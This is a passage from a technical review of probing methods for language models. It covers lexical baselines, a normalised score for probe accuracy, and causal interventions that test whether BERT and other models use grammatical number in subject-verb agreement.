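Garg also calculated floors for four published sets of probes on language models, using classifiers restricted to surface features of the input, such as short sequences of letters and words. For most of the probes the true ceiling is unknown, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

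One set, by Marks and Tegmark, predicts whether a statement is true. On two collections of statements that compare numbers, the text-only classifier was right 97% and 99% of the time, so we could learn very little from a probe trained and tested on either. The more informative tests use different kinds of statements for training and testing. The table gives the scores for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

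| Training statements | Test statements | Text-only floor | Probes (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Cities, including negated statements | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated statements about cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

In the first two tests, U is between 0.92 and 0.98, and surface wording cannot explain the probes' success. Garg does not calculate U for the other two, because their floors are well below chance. Wording that makes a "larger than" statement true makes a "smaller than" statement false, so the text-only classifier got every answer wrong. With a floor of 0, a probe with 55% accuracy would appear to recover 55% of the headroom, although it barely beats guessing. The nearest-noun rule causes the same problem on templates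 where the nearest noun is always an attractor.

Chen and colleagues built another set of probes, which predict facts about the user from the internal vectors of Llama-2-Chat-13B. One group reads the vectors after a prompt that asks the model about the user. The other group, which they used to steer the model, reads them at the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Text-only floor | Probes after a question about the user | Probes for steering |
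|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The text-only classifier did about as well as the probes. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording was bound to reveal that attribute. These scores therefore cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of its user. The design resembles that of an agreement probe that predicts a verb's number from the verb's own vector.

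Probing Llama-2 for the coordinates of places gave mixed results. For places around the world, the spelling of the name explained 61% of the variance, and the probes recovered 70% to 77% of the rest. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% of the variance, and the better of the two probes explained 36%.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) also reports that probes beat text-only baselines at predicting which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were fully right for 60.5%, compared with 38.6% for the best text-only baseline. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.36.

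### What U depends on

The choice of floor matters most. Garg illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of Othello games, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. A floor based on the square's position and the move number scored 62%, so U was 0.33. A floor that also used every disc placed so far, but ignored the flips, scored 80%, so U was −0.30. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe reached 99%, and U was 0.92 even with the richest floor.

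Garg recommends that researchers choose the inputs before looking at the probe's score, and report a series of floors if no single one is the obvious choice. For agreement, the series could start with the most common answer and add the last word, then the nearest noun, then all the nouns in order. Each floor depends on the classifier that estimates it, since a stronger classifier might extract more information from the same words, which would lower U.

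An underestimated ceiling raises the normalised score. In the meta-analysis, linear probes estimated a ceiling of 0.63 for the original data, but the exact value was 0.82. The normalised score was 0.95 with the linear estimates and 0.78 with the exact reference points and a wider choice of probes. For number prediction, a ceiling of 1 is slightly too high because openings like *The sheep near the barn* don't determine the verb's number. If the true ceiling were 0.97, the invented score of 0.92 would give a U of 0.59 instead of 0.48.

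U is also unstable when the floor is close to 1. A change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes U by 0.065 with the last-word floor, but by 0.5 with a floor of 0.98. Sampling error in the floor also affects U. The 95% interval for the last-word table's accuracy, 0.838 to 0.856, gives values of U from 0.51 to 0.44, even if the probe's score is treated as exact.

Garg's formulas use explained variance, but Garg substitutes accuracy for categories such as singular and plural. The two measures can give different results. Suppose that 80% of the verbs after *cabinet* are plural, and that an earlier word divides these sentences into two equal groups, with 99% plural verbs in one and 61% in the other. "Plural" is still the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 80% and the headroom is zero, even though the earlier word explains 23% of the variance and provides 0.2 bits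 of information. A probe that recovered this information would be no more accurate, so researchers who train their own probes should also calculate U from explained variance or bits.

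## What an advantage over a baseline shows

A probe that beats a lexical baseline on agreement may seem to show that the language model represents syntax and relies on it. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The probe scores higher than the baseline, so the model's representation adds information to the words that the baseline uses.
2. The representation adds information, so it encodes syntactic structure.
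3. The representation encodes syntactic structure, so the model uses it to choose the verb.

High scores alone do not establish any of the three steps. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) systematically reviews 147 studies that probed language models for syntax. In its regression on 1,577 accuracy scores, agreement scored 0.17 higher than hierarchical structure and about as high as parts of speech. Individual words predict both agreement and parts of speech well, so these lexical cues may partly explain the ranking.

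### From a higher score to added information

Pimentel and colleagues dispute that a representation can add anything at all. Let S be a sentence, R the representation that a model computes from it, and T the label. I(T; R) is the information, in bits, that R provides about T to a reader with unlimited computing power. The argument has two halves:

- The model computes R from S alone, and processing can only lose information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
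- Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vector, so R identifies S, and I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

The vector of *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet* therefore contains exactly as much information about the verb's number as the five words do. The same would be true of a vector from an untrained network that gave every sentence a different vector. With a perfect probe, the lead over a baseline that sees a single word W would be I(T; S | W), the information that the rest of the sentence adds to W, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

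Real probes are far from perfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' own results show. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best one. They compared multilingual BERT with two lexical baselines. One used static fastText embeddings, and the other represented each word only by its identity. The table gives the remaining uncertainty for English, in bits.

| Task | Without any input | BERT | fastText | Word identity only |
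|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Label of syntactic link | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

BERT's advantage on parts of speech is 0.16 bits over one baseline and 0.41 bits over the other, although both baselines use only the word itself. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText on this task, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. In theory the difference cannot be negative, so Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative result to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data.

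The scores therefore measure how easily a probe can extract information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which the concept of usable information provides. A model can add usable information, so the first step holds, but only for a particular kind of probe and amount of training data.

The amount of training data can even determine which representation scores higher. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to label syntactic links from BERT's input layer and from layer 6. The input layer scored higher with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 scored higher with more. In a similar test on ELMo, joining each input-layer vector to a copy of itself was enough to make the input layer score higher than the contextual layer with up to 2,048 examples.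 The copy adds no information, so an advantage on small training sets can come from vector length alone. Researchers should give both probes inputs of the same length and check that the advantage persists as the training set grows.

### From added information to syntax

Even a genuine gain may have nothing to do with syntax. A word's vector also carries information about neighbouring words, so a probe that receives only that vector may be able to work out relations between words itself, contrary to the common assumption that the model must have done so. To measure this information, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes with one small hidden layer to identify a neighbouring word from a vocabulary of 8,282. Using BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two places away 24.2% and words three places away 14.7%. Using the input layer,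 their accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

A probe might therefore solve a syntactic task from a compressed copy of the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. Agreement seems especially easy to solve this way. In *The keys to the cabinet*, *keys* is three words before *cabinet*, and a probe needs only the number of *keys*, which should be easier to recover than the exact word.

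Kunz and Kuhlmann reviewed four kinds of baseline and found that none can reject the hypothesis:

- Random word vectors test only how well a probe can memorise.
- Random labels test the same thing.
- The input layer has no information about neighbouring words, so a probe on a contextual layer can beat it by using them.
- An untrained encoder does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained model may preserve them better or select more useful ones.

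A decisive baseline would be the same representation with only its syntactic information removed. Nobody can build one without already knowing how the model stores syntax, so Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that a suitable baseline exists. They prefer to describe representations as containing features that make a task easier or harder to learn.

The alternative is to give up on a single decisive baseline and test rival explanations one at a time. This takes a series of nested baselines, each with a larger input than the one before, and sentences on which the simpler explanations give wrong answers. Take the opening

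*Beside the door, the keys to the cabinet usually …*

In *Beside the door, the keys to the cabinet usually …*, the verb must be plural because its subject is *keys*, which is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb. The last word, *usually*, has no number. Almost the same words can form *The door beside the keys to the cabinet usually …*, where the subject is *door*. Each of the three nouns can be singular or plural, which gives eight versions of each opening and 16 in total.

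| Baseline | Answer for the opening with *keys* as subject | Explanation that it tests | Most it can get right out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | singular | A preference for the more common form | 8 |
| Last word (*usually*) | singular, for lack of a better guess | A link between the last word and the verb | 8 |
| Nearest noun (*cabinet*) | singular | Copying or reversing the nearest noun's number | 8 |
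| First noun (*door*) | singular | Copying the first noun's number | 12 |
| All nouns in order | the same as for *The door beside the keys to the cabinet* | Any rule based on the nouns and their order | 12 |
| Every word in its position, with separate contributions added up | may be right | A weighted sum over neighbouring words | 14 |

The single opening would not be enough, because predicting the opposite of the nearest noun's number gives the right answer there but fails when *cabinet* becomes *cabinets*. The versions in which *door* and *keys* differ in number limit the noun-only baseline, because the two constructions then need different verbs.

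The last row is the most relevant to Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis. If a vector merely stored the neighbouring words one by one, a linear probe could only add up their contributions. Let d, k and c stand for the numbers of *door*, *keys* and *cabinet*, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The sum is

αd + βk + γc + δ,

where δ can differ between the two constructions, because one has a comma where the other has *beside*. Now keep *cabinet* fixed and consider the versions in which the other two nouns differ:

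- If *keys* is the subject, the sum must be positive for *door* with *keys* and negative for *doors* with *key*. Subtracting one from the other gives 2(β − α) > 0, so β is larger than α.
- If *door* is the subject, the signs must be the other way round, so α is larger than β.

No weights satisfy both conditions, so the sum gets at least one of these four versions wrong. The same happens with *cabinets*, so the sum gets at most 14 of the 16 right. A linear probe that gets more than 14 right cannot just be adding up separately stored words. The language model must have combined a noun's number with something about the construction before the probe received the vector. A probe with a hidden layer, such as the ones Kunz and Kuhlmann used, could combine them itself, so the argument works only for linear probes.

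Linzen and colleagues' LSTM passed a test of this kind. It was right on 77 of the 80 openings like *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*, while a sum could get at most 70 right if all combinations of singular and plural were equally common. However, that network had been trained directly on number prediction.

A probe could still have learned two templates, such as "the second noun after a comma, otherwise the first". It should therefore be trained on ordinary text, with these constructions appearing only in the test. Some rule based on words and their order will always remain possible, because word order largely determines the structure. If the context-only hypothesis allows any function of any number of neighbouring words, it covers syntax too, and no experiment could reject it. It becomes testable once it specifies how many words the probe may use and how it may combine them.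 "Syntactic" then has the limited but useful meaning that the information identifies the subject in constructions where no simpler specified rule does.

### Removing number from BERT

The third step concerns what the model does with the information. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed number from BERT's vectors and measured how often it still chose the right verb form. They used Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden. For each layer, they trained a linear probe with weights θ and removed the probe's direction from every vector r:

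r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

They then trained a new probe on the altered vectors and removed its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. For nouns, this meant removing between 17 and 70 of the 768 dimensions. The table gives the loss in agreement accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layer | Number removed from the subject noun | Number removed at the hidden verb |
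|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most one point in any layer above the input layer. BERT therefore uses the grammatical number of the subject noun in its earlier layers and the number stored at the verb's position in its later layers.

The experiment also shows that a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that BERT uses what the probe finds. A probe trained on nouns and visible verbs together could also read number almost perfectly from the hidden verb's position, but removing the probe's directions there hardly affected BERT's choices. BERT encoded number separately for nouns and verbs, and removing one word class's directions from the other did no harm.

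Lasri and colleagues state that they make no claims about BERT's syntactic abilities. Their results are strong evidence that BERT uses the number information it encodes, but they don't show that it identifies the subject by syntax. In most Wikipedia sentences the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so removing the subject's number would disrupt a nearest-noun rule just as much as a syntactic one.

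Sentences with attractors could address both steps at once if researchers changed the subject's number and the attractor's number separately. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes two probes suitable for checking such interventions. One tests whether the intervention has changed the subject's number in the vector, and the other tests whether the attractor's number has stayed the same. Both probes are trained on data that was not used to design the intervention.

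A small experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) combines attractors with an intervention. Two-layer transformers learned agreement from template sentences with up to three attractor phrases, whose nouns were randomly singular or plural. Their accuracy was over 99% regardless of the number of attractor phrases. Blocking second-layer attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the same drop required blocking this attention in both layers. Reliance on the nearest noun cannot explain these results, but reliance on the first noun could if the subject always comes first in the template.

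### Information that BERT does not use

Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, found a case where a probe outperforms a word-identity baseline but the model doesn't use the information. They generated 6,000 sentences like *This short boy definitely admires the firefighter* and trained linear probes to predict the subject's number from each word in turn. In BERT's later layers, accuracy was high for every word, including *firefighter*. That word is the same whether one boy or several admire the firefighter, so a baseline given only the word can do no better than chance.

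They then hid the verb and replaced one word's vector with the vector from the matching sentence about *These short boys*. If BERT used the grammatical number stored in that vector, it would switch to plural verbs. BERT did switch when they replaced the vector of the subject, of *this*, or of the hidden verb, each in the layers where BERT used it. Replacing the vector of *short* or *firefighter* had no effect, and replacing the vector of *definitely* had a very small one. RoBERTa and smaller versions of both models gave similar results.

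Hanna and colleagues scored the probes on accuracy, usable information and codelength, which measures how much data a probe needs to learn the task. None of these scores distinguished information the model uses from information it doesn't use. Conditional probing would not have done so either, because the vector of *firefighter* does contain information that the word alone does not.

The evidence on intermediate words is not entirely consistent. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40. They concluded that much of the information passes through other words. Hanna and colleagues changed one word at a time, which could miss information carried by several words together. They also used only short sentences with the same structure.

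An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. When Hanna and colleagues reflected the subject's vector across the probe's boundary between singular and plural, BERT's choices hardly changed, although replacing the whole vector changed them considerably. BERT used the subject's number, but apparently not in the form the probe found.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

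### Syntactic probes and agreement scores

If models rely on the structure that syntactic probes recover, models with better probe scores should be better at agreement. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover syntactic trees, after subtracting each word's input-layer vector to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. They then compared the probes' scores with how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's minimal pairs.

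They also trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, a task without syntax. Some models may have better representations in general, which would improve both their probe scores and their grammar. The control probe should reveal this. The table shows the results for subject-verb agreement, with p-values corrected for testing 13 areas of grammar.

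| Probe | Slope | Variance explained (adjusted R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −0.108 | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal structural | −0.119 | 0.014 | 1.0 |
| Head word | −0.205 | 0.041 | 1.0 |
| Control | −0.343 | 0.151 | 0.178 |

None of the syntactic probes predicted agreement, and all the slopes had the wrong sign. The control probe explained more of the variance than any of them, though its result was not significant either.

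The control probe did reach significance for irregular word forms (slope = 0.287, R² = 0.299, p = 0.009). Agarwal and colleagues therefore distrust the only significant results for the syntactic probes, which concern pronouns such as *himself* (R² = 0.268 and 0.364). If a probe without syntax can predict a grammar score this well, an isolated association is weak evidence that the grammar depends on what the probe measures. However, the control result was not significant (p = 0.568) when the control probe used the layers chosen for the head-word probe.

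A probe's score for a whole tree includes many links that agreement does not need. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also checked whether the structural probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between *prints* and *aggravate* in *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*. They used two difficult sets of agreement sentences and two sets of questions. In three of the four sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed on 40% to 60% of items. If a probe finds the link in half of the sentences, unrelated outcomes would differ 50% of the time however accurate the model is, so the probe's success is a poor predictor of the model's.

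These results are a serious problem for using syntactic probe scores to judge a model's grammar, but they are less damaging to the claim that a particular model uses syntax. Agarwal and colleagues compared models without intervening in any of them, and a model could represent the subject in a form that does not match linguists' trees. They also tested tree probes, so their results do not apply directly to probes that predict the verb's number.

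Probes can also judge grammaticality better than the model's own outputs do. Li and Kim ranked minimal pairs with their grammaticality probes and with the models' probabilities. The probes' advantage ranged from −13.4% to +6.9% and tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.79). The vectors in the largest models may therefore contain information about grammaticality that the models' probabilities do not fully reflect.

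### Interventions across languages

Two studies from August 2026 tested whether models use the same internal machinery for agreement in different languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, examined agreement in twelve languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They took pairs such as *The man near the cabinet* and *The men near the cabinet* and looked for a single direction a that controls the verb. If b is a vector from the first sentence and s the corresponding vector from the second, the intervention replaces b with

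b + ((s − b) · a) a.

This changes b only along the direction a. Training adjusted a until the model switched from *is* to *are*. The researchers then applied the direction learned in one language to the others.

Learning a direction carries the same risk as training a probe, because it may fit the particular words in the examples. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, warn that studies of this type have not checked enough whether their results generalise. Boguraev and colleagues ran three controls:

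- **Random labels:** whether the intervention also shifts the model's preference between unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*.
- **Other constructions:** whether it affects pronoun gender or the objects of embedded questions.
- **New verbs:** whether a direction learned with *is* and *are* also works for *has* and *have*.

The intervention should fail the first two tests and pass the third. In all four models, it had a significantly larger effect on agreement in other languages than in the first two controls, and results with new verbs were broadly similar. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar.

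A stored list of English verb forms could not produce this pattern. However, the random-label control, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, involves no training on the random labels, so it only tests whether the intervention's effect is specific to agreement. The new-verb control is a better test for memorisation.

They also considered whether the direction only links translations of the same words, and cite the stronger transfer between similar languages as evidence against this. But in their data, languages with similar grammar also shared more related words, so this evidence is not decisive. As in the English example, the subject in their templates is the first noun, so the direction could encode the first noun's number rather than the subject's.

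In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) involved in agreement. They covered 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts had the form *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she*. They ran the model on a prompt with a different pronoun, inserted the output that one head had produced on the original prompt, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the original verb form.

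The important attention heads were similar across languages that mark person or number on the verb. English resembled these languages more closely in the third person singular, where it adds an *-s*, than elsewhere. When a head was important in two such languages, it distributed its attention similarly in both. This is good evidence that models reuse the same components to inflect verbs in different languages, but not that they can find a subject, because the pronoun is the only candidate. A lexical baseline that saw only the pronoun would always be right, so a model could not gain an advantage over it by using syntax.

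### What a researcher can write

Interventions and baselines address different steps, so neither can replace the other. In the table, the second, third and fourth rows each depend on the evidence in the rows above them.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe beats the most common answer | "A linear probe can predict the verb's number from this representation." |
| It also beats static-embedding, last-word and noun-only baselines with the same training and test sentences | "The representation makes information available to a linear probe that these words do not provide." |
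| The lead holds with and without attractors, with the subject in different positions, and with new words and constructions | "The information identifies the subject in the constructions tested, and the simpler rules tested do not explain it." |
| Changing this information changes the verb, while random directions and changes to other nouns' number do not | "The model uses information about the subject's number to choose the verb in these constructions." |
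| An intervention works, but only where the subject is the first or nearest noun | "The model uses the number of this noun to choose the verb." |

A claim that a probe beats a baseline should name the baseline. Wang and colleagues could write that their probe predicts the verb's number more accurately than a last-word table, but not that it does better than the preceding nouns alone would allow, because they did not compare it with a noun-only baseline. High accuracy also does not show that the information is prominent in the vectors. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that probes could recover phonetic features from layers of speech models where those features accounted for almost none of the variation in the vectors.
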